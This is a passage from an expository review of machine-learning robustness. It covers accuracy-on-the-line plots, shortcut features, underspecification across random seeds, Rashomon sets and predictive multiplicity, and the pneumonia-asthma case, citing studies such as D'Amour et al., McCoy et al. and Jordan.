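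R² also depends on how widely the models' accuracies vary. If a developer's candidates had only a tenth of the spread but the same scatter around the line, an R² of 0.996 would fall to about 0.71, and one of 0.984 to about 0.38. Most published plots include everything from outdated methods to the state of the art, whereas a developer near the end of a project is usually comparing several good models from the same family. The plots are therefore strong evidence against deploying a model that is ten points behind, but weak evidence for preferring one that is half a point ahead. Choosing the wrong model from a close group usually sacrifices little accuracy on the second dataset if the points lie near the line, but it can sacrifice a lot if they scatter widely.

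### Why the points form a line, and when they don't

Miller and colleagues offer a simplified model of how such a line can arise. Each example is a point in d-dimensional space. The two classes form round clouds centred on μ and −μ, each with spread σ. A linear classifier with weights θ is right with probability Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)).

In the new data, the centre moves to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and the spread becomes γσ. Substituting these values into the formula and taking probits gives

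Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + β θ·Δ / (γσ‖θ‖).

The first term on the right is a straight line that is the same for every classifier. The second is the classifier's deviation from that line, which depends on how closely its weights align with the direction of the change. In many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed in advance. With 100,000 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between them is below 0.009 in absolute value with a probability of at least 95%, so the deviations are close to zero. With 100 dimensions, the limit is 0.27.

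The argument requires the change in the data to be unrelated to what the classifiers learned. Miller and colleagues note that the line can disappear if an adversary who knows the models picks the direction of the change. This can also happen without an adversary, if some models depend on a shortcut feature and the data change in that feature. θ·Δ is then large for those models and small for the others, so the models no longer fall on one line.

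The linear relationship between models' accuracies on the two datasets can also weaken if the new data vary in a different way. When Miller and colleagues added random noise to CIFAR-10 images, the R² between accuracy on the original images and accuracy on the noisy ones was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when they gave the noise the same pattern of variation as the images.

The most worrying exception is Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images in which models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% at a new hospital. Much of the shift comes from differences in how hospitals stain and scan tissue. Neither averaging each model over ten training runs nor training on ImageNet first removed the variation. Training on heavily altered copies of the images reduced it considerably but did not eliminate it. Miller and colleagues suspect that the variation arises partly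 because many images from the same slide or hospital look alike, so the test set contains fewer independent examples than its size suggests. Their experiment with CIFAR-10 supports this: filling the test set with near-copies of a few images made out-of-distribution accuracy more variable.

The plots also depend on which models the researchers include. If every model learned the same shortcut with varying success, the points could form a neat line, and the plot wouldn't show that a model without the shortcut does better on the new data. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Teney and colleagues showed in 2023 that including more diverse models reveals other patterns in some real-world datasets. The 2023 paper is titled *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World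 Datasets*, where ID means in-distribution and OOD means out-of-distribution. An inverse correlation is worse for a developer than no correlation, because the model with the highest held-out score then tends to do badly on the new data.

Noisy labels are another possible cause. Sanyal and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the Wrong Line*, trace inverse correlations to noisy data combined with irrelevant features or shortcuts. To illustrate one way noise and a shortcut could interact, suppose 15% of the recorded labels are wrong in both the training and held-out data. A model that always recognises the true category will match only 85% of the recorded labels. If a mark on the image matches 90% of them, a model that relies on the mark will score five points higher. Where the mark is missing or means something else, that model may do no better than guessing, while the other is still always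 right. With clean labels, the better model would have scored 100% and ranked first.

### Whether the benchmarks include harmful changes

The many neat lines could mean that shortcuts rarely do much damage outside the laboratory, or that researchers have been testing models on the wrong data. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue for the second explanation in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*. Domain generalization studies how to train models that still work on data from new sources, and its benchmarks are supposed to penalise models for relying on shortcuts. On many of them, ordinary training with no special protection achieves the highest out-of-distribution accuracy. The paper attributes this to test data in which the shortcuts never change in a way that hurts the models relying on them.

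Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model trained on photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. The model may learn to call any animal on grass a cow. New photographs from a different country, taken with different cameras, will not reveal the mistake if the cows are still on grass.

Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo derived a condition for a useful test in an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*. The link between the shortcut and the label must reverse in the new data or become weak enough relative to the noise. They showed that benchmarks with such a reversal do not have a strong positive correlation between the two accuracies.

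In the invented example from the discussion of statistical theory, Model A relies on a shortcut and Model B is steadily 85% accurate. If the shortcut still agrees with the label in 90% of cases in a benchmark's new data, A beats B there too, and the benchmark appears to confirm the choice of A. But the result would not show that A does worse than B where the agreement is only 50%.

This weakens the evidence from accuracy on the line but doesn't overturn it. A line shows that the order of the models survived one change of data, so a developer who expects a similar change has some reason to think the order will hold again. It isn't evidence about a change that reverses a shortcut. Benchmarks picked for convenience can't show how often such changes happen in practice, and benchmarks picked because they lack a line would exaggerate how often held-out accuracy misleads.

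### Subsets in which the order reverses

A single accuracy figure for the new data can also hide groups of examples on which the better-ranked models do worse. Salaudeen and colleagues built a search procedure, OODSelect, to find such groups. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each benchmark and recorded which new examples each model got right. OODSelect then searches for a subset of a given size on which models with higher held-out accuracy have lower accuracy.

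Trying every subset is impossible, so the procedure gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts all the weights gradually. At each step it lowers the sum

correlation + λ (S − total weight)²,

where the correlation is between the models' held-out accuracy and their accuracy on the weighted examples, both on the probit scale. The second part, whose importance λ controls, keeps the total weight near S. In effect, the search collects examples that the generally stronger models miss and the generally weaker ones get right.

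The table gives two correlations for each benchmark. Pearson's measures how closely the models' probits follow a straight line, and Spearman's uses only their ranks. The subset in each row is the largest that Salaudeen and colleagues list as having a clear negative correlation, which they define as a Pearson's of −0.3 or lower.

| New data | Pearson, all examples | Spearman, all examples | Subset, share of examples | Pearson, subset | Spearman, subset |
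|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, another hospital system | 0.85 | 0.84 | 77% | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments, other groups of people | 0.98 | 0.90 | 47% | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tissue images, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 27% | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Tissue images, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 41% | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Wildlife photographs, another location | 0.89 | 0.60 | 25% | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Everyday objects, another collection | 0.95 | 0.61 | 30% | −0.33 | −0.43 |
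| Objects in sketches | 0.81 | 0.67 | 6% | −0.30 | 0.35 |

In the columns for all examples, the everyday objects have a Pearson correlation of 0.95, which looks like near-perfect agreement, but a rank correlation of only 0.61. A few very weak models can produce a high Pearson correlation even when the good models rank inconsistently across the two datasets. At hospital 5, the rank correlation is 0.48. If the ranks there behave like those of normally distributed scores, only about two in three randomly chosen pairs of models would keep their order. For a developer choosing a model, how well the ranking transfers is more relevant than the straight-line fit, and on most of these benchmarks it transfers clearly less well than that fit suggests.

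The subsets need more caution, because a search this large will find a negative correlation even in pure noise. Suppose there are 1,000 models and 20,000 examples, and a model's held-out accuracy has no connection to which examples it gets right. By chance, about half of the examples will have a slightly negative correlation with held-out accuracy, averaging −0.025. If a search collects those 10,000 examples, these small correlations add up, and accuracy on the collection will have a correlation of about −0.93 with held-out accuracy. A strong negative correlation among the models used in the search is therefore worthless as evidence.

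To guard against this, Salaudeen and colleagues search with 60% of the models, use another 20% to pick the best version of the search, and report the correlation for the remaining 20%. A chance correlation in the first group would not carry over to the last, so in the imaginary case the final correlation would be close to zero. On the chest X-rays it was −0.99 for a subset of 10,000 images, which chance can't explain.

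A random split puts near-identical networks in both groups, so the models in the last group might still have resembled those in the first too closely. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore repeated the search with entirely different families of architecture in the two groups. The chest X-ray correlations became weaker, but the conclusion held. Random subsets of the examples gave positive correlations like those for the full data, and picking the examples least like the training data, as judged by an image-recognition model, also failed to find the reversals. But the researchers split only the models and not the examples, so the correlations describe the same images that the search selected. A hospital cannot use them to tell whether its next patient belongs to the group where the correlation reverses.

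Causes other than shortcuts are harder to rule out. In a yes/no task, better models match fewer wrong labels, so a set of mislabelled examples would produce an inverse correlation without any shortcut. To exclude label noise and general difficulty, Salaudeen and colleagues also examined the examples that most models got wrong, and found correlations near zero in most cases. Their detailed results for hospital 5 are less clear. Selecting images by difficulty alone reverses the ranking there, with a rank correlation of −0.74 on the 2,500 most misclassified images, whereas the OODSelect subset of the same size has a rank correlation of +0.26.

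The contents of the subsets offer some support for the shortcut explanation. In the chest X-rays, models that did better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the pleura, the membrane around the lungs, and on those with an enlarged space between the lungs. In the wildlife photographs, the search tended to leave out bobcats in the middle of a daylight picture and to select partly hidden ones and infrared shots. Most of the benchmarks have no such records to check against, and automatic descriptions of the subsets were inconsistent. Models that match images with text and were not trained on these tasks mostly kept their order on the selected images, with correlations from 0.62 to 1.00. This fits the idea that the reversals come from something the other models learned in training, but Salaudeen and colleagues warn that the image-text models may have seen the public datasets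 before.

The abstract of the conference version is also more cautious than the preprint's. The preprint says the positive correlation is "often" an artifact of mixing different kinds of examples, while the conference version says only that it "can be" one.

A large subset can also show a strong negative correlation even when the models' accuracies on it differ little. Correlation measures how regular a relationship is, not how much accuracy is at stake, and examples that every model gets right add to a subset's size without changing its correlation. Suppose a set of 71,433 X-rays contains a subset of 55,000. Every model gets 50,000 of these right, and on the other 5,000, accuracy falls steadily from 60% for the model with the lowest held-out score to 40% for the one with the highest. The correlation across the subset is strongly negative, but those two models' accuracies on it are 96.4%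 and 94.5%. If their accuracies on the remaining 16,433 images are 60% and 90%, the model with the higher held-out score is more accurate on the full set, at 93.5% compared with 88.0%. That model would be the better choice for a hospital whose patients resemble the full set, but not for a clinic that mostly treats patients like those in the 5,000.

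## Models trained the same way with equal held-out accuracy

The models on an accuracy-on-the-line plot differ in architecture, size and training data, and any of these could explain why one performs better on new data than another. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues kept the data, architecture and training procedure fixed and changed only a detail that nobody expects to matter, usually the random seed. The seed determines the random parts of training, such as a network's initial weights and the order of the examples. They checked that the resulting models had nearly equal held-out scores and then ran stress tests, each checking one required behaviour that ordinary held-out data do not test. If the scores on a stress test vary widely from seed to seed, the training procedure is underspecified.

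One of their examples involves no neural network. Early in an epidemic, almost everyone is still susceptible, and the number of infected people, I, grows according to

dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D) I,

where β is the transmission rate per day and D is the number of days for which a person stays infectious. Early case counts therefore reveal only the difference β − 1/D. A model with β = 0.3 and D = 10 and a model with β = 0.7 and D = 2 both have a growth rate of 0.2 per day, so they fit the early data equally well, including any early days that the forecaster holds out. But in the standard equations the share of people infected at the peak is 1 − (1 + ln R)/R, where R = βD. The 10-day model forecasts a peak of 30% of the population, and the 2-day model forecasts 4.5%. In the simulations that D'Amour and colleagues ran, the forecast depended on the value of D at which the fitting started.

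### Stress tests on images

D'Amour and colleagues use three kinds of stress test. A stratified test splits ordinary test data into subgroups, such as patients with different skin types, and compares a model's accuracy across them. A shifted test measures average accuracy on data that differ from the training data in a known way, such as images from another camera. A contrastive test uses matched pairs of inputs that differ in one detail, such as "man" or "woman", and checks whether the output changes when it should not. Contrastive tests can expose faults that an average over many examples would hide.

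The researchers also studied a network intended for clinical use, which detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, in photographs of the retina. The photographs came from the United States and from eye hospitals in India. The researchers made ten models by fine-tuning an already trained network (continuing its training on the new task), changing only the random initial weights at that stage. For the shifted test, they ran the ten models on 287 photographs from a camera type absent from the training data.

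The researchers measured each model's AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen diseased eye a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. The ten AUCs varied more on the new camera than on the 3,712 photographs of the standard test set. Scores vary more on small test sets, but the difference was still significant after the researchers adjusted for test set size (z = 2.47, one-sided p = 0.007). They also compared two of the models on calibration, or how closely predicted risks match the actual frequency of disease. The two models' calibration was nearly identical for the four familiar camera types and clearly different for the new one, so a clinic with the new camera would get different risk estimates depending on which model it used. With ten models and one new camera, the experiment shows that the models differ but gives only a rough idea of how much.

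A test of ten skin-condition classifiers, stratified by skin type, gave weaker evidence. Accuracy within some skin types varied more between models than overall accuracy did. The researchers checked four skin types for more variation than chance would readily explain and found it only in type IV (p = 0.03). They describe these results as exploratory.

In the larger ImageNet experiment, the researchers trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, 50 times. They also fine-tuned BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger image collection, 30 times. They tested all 80 models on ObjectNet and on ImageNet-C, a copy of the ImageNet validation set with artificial damage such as blur. They used the strongest level of damage. The table gives the mean accuracy, with the standard deviation across training runs in brackets.

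| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

With a standard deviation of 2.4 points, the best and worst of 50 models are typically about 11 points apart. So two ResNet-50 models with almost the same validation accuracy could score 14% and 25% on pixelated images. Accuracy on ObjectNet varies much less. A statistical test showed that this variation was more than chance, but at a few tenths of a point it would rarely matter to a developer.

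BiT has higher validation accuracy than ResNet-50 and does better on every kind of image. Validation accuracy is much less useful for choosing between runs of the same architecture. None of its correlations with accuracy on the damaged images was clearly different from zero. For ObjectNet, the rank correlation was 0.22 among the ResNet-50 runs, which could be chance, and 0.47 among the BiT runs, which probably is not.

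### A hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, found much larger differences between language models. They fine-tuned the same pretrained model, BERT, 100 times on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Only the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the small classifier on top of BERT varied between runs.

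The copies were almost interchangeable on held-out MNLI pairs. Their accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and on average two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs. All 100 were right on 66% of the pairs, and all 100 were wrong on 5%.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to detect reliance on shortcuts. One shortcut is to treat a sentence as implying any other sentence made of the same words. This often works on ordinary text, but "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". The table covers pairs like this, where the words overlap but the first sentence does not imply the second, and guessing would score 50%.

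| Sentence type | Lowest of 100 copies | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Prepositional phrase ("the judge behind the manager") | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause ("the banker who the tourists saw") | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Conjunction ("the presidents and the tourists") | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive ("the senators were helped by the managers") | 0% | 1% | 4% |

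These differences are far too large to be noise. Even with only 100 independent examples of swapped subjects and objects, chance would produce a standard deviation of at most 5 points in a model's score, but the standard deviation across the copies was 17 points. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later analysis of the same 100 copies by Juneja and colleagues, who found that the more and less successful copies occupy separate basins, which are regions of weight settings with low training error separated by settings with higher error. The copies therefore seem to have learned different solutions rather than slightly better and worse versions of the same one.

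Across the five types together, the copies' scores ranged from 5% to 55%, so even the best copy was only just above guessing. HANS also consists of artificial sentence pairs chosen to be difficult, and a user whose text rarely contained such pairs might never notice which copy was in use.

D'Amour and colleagues also repeated the pretraining, using five versions of a larger BERT, each pretrained with a different seed, and fine-tuning each version 20 times. Accuracy on MNLI again stayed within about one point, and its rank correlation with accuracy on HANS was only 0.07. Its correlation with performance on misspelled text was somewhat higher, at 0.40 and 0.43 on two test sets. Scores on the stress tests were also mostly weakly correlated with one another, so a developer who picks the model with the best HANS score cannot assume that it will do well on other tests, such as negation.

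They also tested models fine-tuned from the same five pretrained versions for gender stereotypes. All 100 fine-tuned models rated how similar two sentences are, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings. For each profession, the researchers measured how much more similar each model rated a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" to "a woman is walking" than to "a man is walking". They then correlated this difference with the percentage of women in each profession in US labour statistics. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models and was only weakly related to performance on the task (rank correlation 0.21), so a model could be accurate without relying heavily on the stereotype. In a second task, working out what a pronoun refers to, models from the same pretraining run tended to have similar levels of stereotyping, so a developer who fine-tunes someone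 else's pretrained model may inherit its level of stereotyping.

### Structural conflict and underspecification

A model may rely on a shortcut because the shortcut improves its held-out score, or because the training procedure happened to pick that model from several with the same score. D'Amour and colleagues call the first situation a structural failure. Their example is a skin cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous, sometimes using information not in the image, so the most accurate model on such images had to use the ink. But there would be no ink in a clinic that used the classifier to help make the diagnosis.

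Models A, B and C from the discussion of statistical theory illustrate the difference between structural conflict and underspecification. Model A's shortcut lifts its validation score above that of the steadier Model B. This is a structural conflict, because any procedure that maximises held-out accuracy will choose A, however often the developer retrains. Models B and C tie on the validation data, but only C relies on a shortcut. This is underspecification, because the procedure may return C even though B is sound and has the same held-out accuracy. The newsgroups classifiers were a case of structural conflict, since the headers raised held-out accuracy.

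In a structural conflict, the developer has to change the data or accept a lower held-out score. With underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues stress that extra tests or constraints can lead to a better model without lowering held-out accuracy. Retraining can help tell the two apart, because a fault caused by a structural conflict should appear in every retrained model, while one caused by underspecification appears in only some.

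The 100 fine-tuned copies of BERT differed greatly on sentences with swapped subjects and objects, which points to underspecification, but all of them failed on passives. That uniform failure could reflect a structural conflict, or the copies may have inherited a tendency from their shared pretrained weights that fine-tuning rarely changes. Varying the seed produces only a few of the models that would fit the data, so D'Amour and colleagues consider their method a conservative check.

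### Rashomon sets

The idea that many models can fit the same data equally well is older than deep learning. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) called it the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. He was criticising statisticians who assume that a particular process generated their data. Rudin (2025) explains in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that if many different models are equally good, such a statistician cannot determine which of them generated the data.

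For a class of models F, a loss L and a small margin ε, the Rashomon set is

{ f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε },

where f* is the model in F with the lowest loss. L may be the error on the training data or on data from the same source. The definition does not mention data from anywhere else, and Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, point to this as the main difference from underspecification, which concerns how the models behave after a shift.

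The members of a Rashomon set can disagree even on familiar data, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Under the formal definition in *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination* (2021), it is enough for one near-optimal model to differ from the best one on a single example. Almost any real problem would meet that condition, so the amount of disagreement matters more. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, proposed two measures of it, both relative to a baseline model:

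- discrepancy is the largest share of examples on which any single model in the set disagrees with the baseline;
- ambiguity is the share of examples on which at least one model in the set disagrees with the baseline.

If the set contains three other models, and each disagrees with the baseline on a different one of ten examples, the discrepancy is 10% and the ambiguity is 30%.

Discrepancy is limited in a yes/no task because exactly one of two disagreeing models is wrong. The share of examples on which they disagree therefore cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. Two models with 90% accuracy can disagree on at most 20% of examples, and two with 65% accuracy on at most 70%. Multiplicity can therefore be much worse when outcomes are hard to predict, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. For COMPAS, a set of records about US defendants, *Collaborative Filtering under Model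 Uncertainty* (2020) cites Marx and colleagues' finding that giving up one percentage point of accuracy allows a discrepancy of over 17% and an ambiguity of 44%. Marx and colleagues found these worst cases by searching through all linear classifiers within that margin, and ordinary retraining would usually turn up less disagreement.

Conflicting predictions can affect some groups more than others. On a related dataset about violent crime, Marx and colleagues found that 72.9% of African-Americans and 37.2% of Caucasians received conflicting predictions from models within one point of the best. But the group most affected changes with the problem and the method. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022), which studies predicted risks instead of yes/no answers, reports an ambiguity of 39% for African-Americans, 49% for Caucasians and 98% for Hispanics in predictions of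 rearrest. The results also depend on which performance measure is used to judge models "equally good".

### Different evidence behind similar scores

Models can also reach similar accuracy, or even make the same prediction, while relying on different parts of the input. Several recent studies compare feature attributions across such models.

In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, Bensmail (2026) trained 10,000 logistic regression models to distinguish tumours from normal tissue by gene activity. She used 100 random splits of the data and, on each split, 100 strengths of regularisation, a penalty on large weights that keeps a model from fitting noise. Mean accuracy was 98.4%, and the strongly and weakly regularised models differed by only 0.21 points, but they ranked different genes highest. The gene HMGCS2 was among the top 50 for the strongly regularised models in 73 of the 100 splits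 and for the weakly regularised ones in none. The gene CCK was among the top 50 for the strongly regularised models in 2 splits and for the weakly regularised ones in 87.

Such changes can happen partly because of the usual penalty, the sum of the squared weights. If two genes always rise and fall together, a model can make the same predictions by giving each a weight of 1 or by giving one a weight of 2 and the other 0. The penalty is 2 in the first case and 4 in the second, so a strong penalty tends to spread the weight across correlated genes, which moves many of them up or down the ranking.

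Researchers often train models over a grid of settings, average the attributions and publish the top genes. Bensmail simulated this procedure for 350 imaginary researchers and found that the centre of the grid largely determined which model the published list most resembled (rank correlation 0.92). HMGCS2 never made the list in 50 simulated reports that used a conventional grid. But when she retrained a set of boosted decision trees with different seeds, the attributions mostly agreed.

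Whether two models count as equally accurate also depends on the margin allowed. Bensmail treats models within one percentage point as interchangeable. At 98.4% accuracy, one point is more than half of the errors, so a hospital would not consider some models within that margin equal. The observed difference of 0.21 points is about an eighth of the errors.

Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, applied SHAP, a widely used method for estimating how much each feature contributes to a prediction, to four kinds of tree-based model and logistic regression on 24 datasets. The comparison covered only cases where all five models made the same prediction. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the two models' rankings of the features had a correlation below 0.5. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and logistic regression.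 In a dataset about income, one tree-based model relied most on marital status, relationship and occupation, while logistic regression relied most on education, sex and age. Someone checking for sex discrimination might flag one model and pass the other, even when both make the same prediction about a person.

However, all five models agreed on only 68.3% of cases on average, and logistic regression had a mean accuracy of 79.2%, compared with 81.8% to 82.7% for the others. The gap between the two average correlations also depends on the attribution method. SHAP used an exact calculation for the trees and an approximation for logistic regression. When Thackshanaramana applied LIME to five of the datasets, the gap shrank from 0.26 to 0.08.

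The paper puts most weight on another experiment, in which pairs of XGBoost models (a type of boosted tree) with different seeds had perfectly matching attributions. That result may be weak evidence about retraining, because XGBoost's default settings involve almost no randomness and a new seed probably produced the same model. Neural networks do vary, and in 34.4% of the comparisons between two of them, the correlation was below 0.5.

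A developer can also search for models that use different evidence. In *Finding Multiple Interpretations in Datasets*, Chak and Anderson (2026) trained ten ordinary networks on gene activity in breast tumours, then three more with a penalty for relying on the same genes as earlier models. The ten had test accuracies between 77.5% and 83.6% and shared nine of their top 25 genes. The three scored 82.2%, 78.2% and 80.6%, and their top-25 lists did not overlap. The paper's results show that 26 of these 75 genes also appeared in the ordinary networks' lists, although its conclusion calls the two sets of lists "entirely disjoint". The third of the penalised models incurred a far larger penalty for using many genes at once, so its top 25 probably describe it less well.

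Teney and colleagues similarly obtained three models that answer questions about photographs. The models gave the same answers to most training and validation questions but relied on different objects in the pictures. Like the pairs of random forests that Ribeiro and colleagues selected, they show that different solutions exist, but not how often ordinary training would produce them.

### When features stop moving together

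Such differences can be harmless. If two genes carry the same information, a model can use either one and make the same predictions. Suppose one model relies on a yes/no feature and another relies on a second feature that matches the first in 99% of cases. The models disagree on 1% of cases, so their accuracies can differ by at most one percentage point, even if their attributions have nothing in common. The different attributions are a problem for a biologist who wants to know which gene matters, but not for a hospital that only needs the prediction.

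This holds only while the features stay correlated. If they agree in 70% of cases in another population, the two models' accuracies can differ by up to 30 points. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, gives a historical example. Nineteenth-century doctors who blamed disease on bad air could predict outbreaks fairly well, because foul smells and germs tended to occur in the same places. More observations of the same kind could not show which theory was right, so researchers needed evidence from situations where smells or germs occurred without the other.

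D'Amour and colleagues tested this with polygenic risk scores, which predict a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. Neighbouring variants are often inherited together, so developers group them into clusters and use one variant from each. The researchers built 1,000 scores for the pressure inside the eye, each using a different choice of variants. All of the scores did about equally well on held-out data from the mostly British training population. Their performance varied far more on people whom the study classed as non-British, and its rank correlation with performance on the British data was only 0.135. If the ranks behave like those of normally distributed values, the better of two scores on the British data would also be better on the other group about 55% of the time. The standard method of choosing variants was slightly ahead on the British data and no better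 than the rest on the non-British data.

When two models' attributions differ because features are correlated, the difference is little cause for concern as long as new data resemble the old. After a shift, the developer needs to check whether the correlation still holds, which requires no labels if both features are recorded in the new data.

### How much of the difference between seeds is real

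A difference in accuracy between two models that differ only in random seed may be specific to the test set used. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained the same small network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on the 10,000 test images averaged 94.42%, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 percentage points apart. He then split the test images into two halves. The quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other.

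The variation comes from images on which the network is right in some runs and wrong in others. If each of these were an independent coin toss with its own probability, the accuracies would have a standard deviation of 0.145 points. The observed figure was 0.149. Subtracting the variances leaves the part that the coin tosses do not explain:

√(0.149² − 0.145²) ≈ 0.03 points.

This is Jordan's estimate of how much the models' true accuracies differ on an unlimited supply of similar images. For ImageNet, he found almost the same figure, 0.034. Retraining a network many times and keeping the run with the best validation score is therefore wasted effort in these cases, because the runs are equally good on such data.

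Unstable training is an exception. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 points for the larger one, because some of the larger model's runs went badly wrong. Choosing by validation accuracy helps here because it identifies the failed runs.

The other exception is distribution shift. When Jordan tested 1,000 ImageNet networks on sketches of the same kinds of object, the standard deviation of their true accuracies was 0.257 points, more than seven times that on ordinary ImageNet images. He does not know why the differences appear only after a shift. They are still small in practice, as the best and worst of 50 runs will typically differ by just over one point.

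The finding also helps explain why validation accuracy predicted the stress tests so poorly. The validation accuracies of the 50 ResNet-50 models had a standard deviation of 0.11 points. If their true accuracies varied by only 0.034 points, as those of Jordan's smaller networks did, then about 90% of the variance in validation accuracy was noise. Even if true in-distribution accuracy completely determined a stress test result, the correlation between validation accuracy and that result would be only about 0.3. A much larger validation set could reveal a stronger correlation, but the developer would be choosing between models whose true accuracies differ by hundredths of a point.

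The test-set effect therefore accounts for most of the differences between seeds on familiar data, but not for the large differences on some stress tests. A model's score on the 50,000 pixelated ImageNet images has a standard error of less than 0.2 points, but the standard deviation between seeds was 2.4 points. After a shift, the effect of the seed ranges from a quarter of a point on sketches to 17 points on sentences with the subject and object swapped. A developer can measure this effect for a particular task by retraining the chosen model a few times and running each copy on the relevant stress test. Because the copies can differ so much, one copy's result does not apply to another, so the copy put into use has to be one of those tested.

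## Outside validation and audits of medical and image classifiers

D'Amour and colleagues designed their stress tests to reveal differences between models. Other researchers have checked accurate classifiers in one of two ways. External validation tests a finished model on data from a different place or time than the data used to build it. An audit examines what the model relies on, usually with feature attributions or by editing the input and seeing how the output changes.

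### Pneumonia and asthma

In the mid-1990s, a US project tested whether machine learning could help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit and which to treat at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) applied eight methods to the records of 9,847 hospital patients and tested the models on another 4,352, of whom 11% died. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, but that the researchers considered them too risky for real patients and used logistic regression instead.

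The worry came from another of the methods, which produced readable rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually put these patients straight into intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher. A model that had learned this pattern could have led doctors to send home some of the patients who most needed hospital care.

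The labels recorded whether patients died after hospital treatment, while the doctors needed to know who would die without it. Suppose that 5% of asthmatic patients die in intensive care and that 25% would die at home. Everyone in the held-out data had hospital treatment, so correcting the model's risk for asthmatic patients from 5% to 25% lowers its held-out score. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, adds that the uncorrected model would suit a health insurer, who presumably wants to know how patients fare under the usual care. External validation would not expose the mismatch between the labels and what the doctors needed to know if the other hospitals also put asthmatic patients in intensive care.

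Cooper and colleagues acknowledged that their project assumed a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. This assumption fails for patients with asthma. They could not test it directly, because sending patients home at random would be unethical. Instead, they suggested a trial that gives the predictions to randomly chosen doctors and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients.

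The accuracy the researchers gave up depends on the dataset and the measure. On one dataset, the neural network had an AUC (here, the chance of rating a patient who died as riskier than one who survived) of 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. On the data that Cooper and colleagues used, the network's lead was only about 0.02. Cooper and colleagues used a measure closer to the decision of whom to admit. They counted the deaths among the patients a model rated safest, from 10% to 60% of the total. All eight models were within one percentage point of each other, and the researchers estimated that telling logistic regression apart from the others would take between 27,419 and 2.6 million patients. The measure matters because sending home a patient who then dies is much worse than admitting one who would have recovered anyway. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) had already warned, in *The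 use of misclassification costs to learn rule based decision support*, that the most accurate model may not have the balance of errors that doctors want.

The case is weaker evidence against held-out accuracy than it may seem. Logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the researchers could see the weight on asthma and change it. They inferred from the rules that the neural network had learned the same thing, and nobody tested the network on new patients. They also knew how to fix the asthma problem in the network, for instance by retraining it without asthmatic patients, but they rejected the network because they could not tell what else might need fixing.

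A later model gave them some support. Caruana and colleagues returned to the same patients using a model that draws a separate risk curve for each feature and adds a few interactions between pairs of features, so a doctor can inspect or delete any part. In this model, a history of chest pain and chronic lung disease also lowered the predicted risk of death, probably because such patients get care earlier. The abstract for a 2017 AAAS talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, expresses the belief that the 1990s network had learned similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease without anyone noticing.

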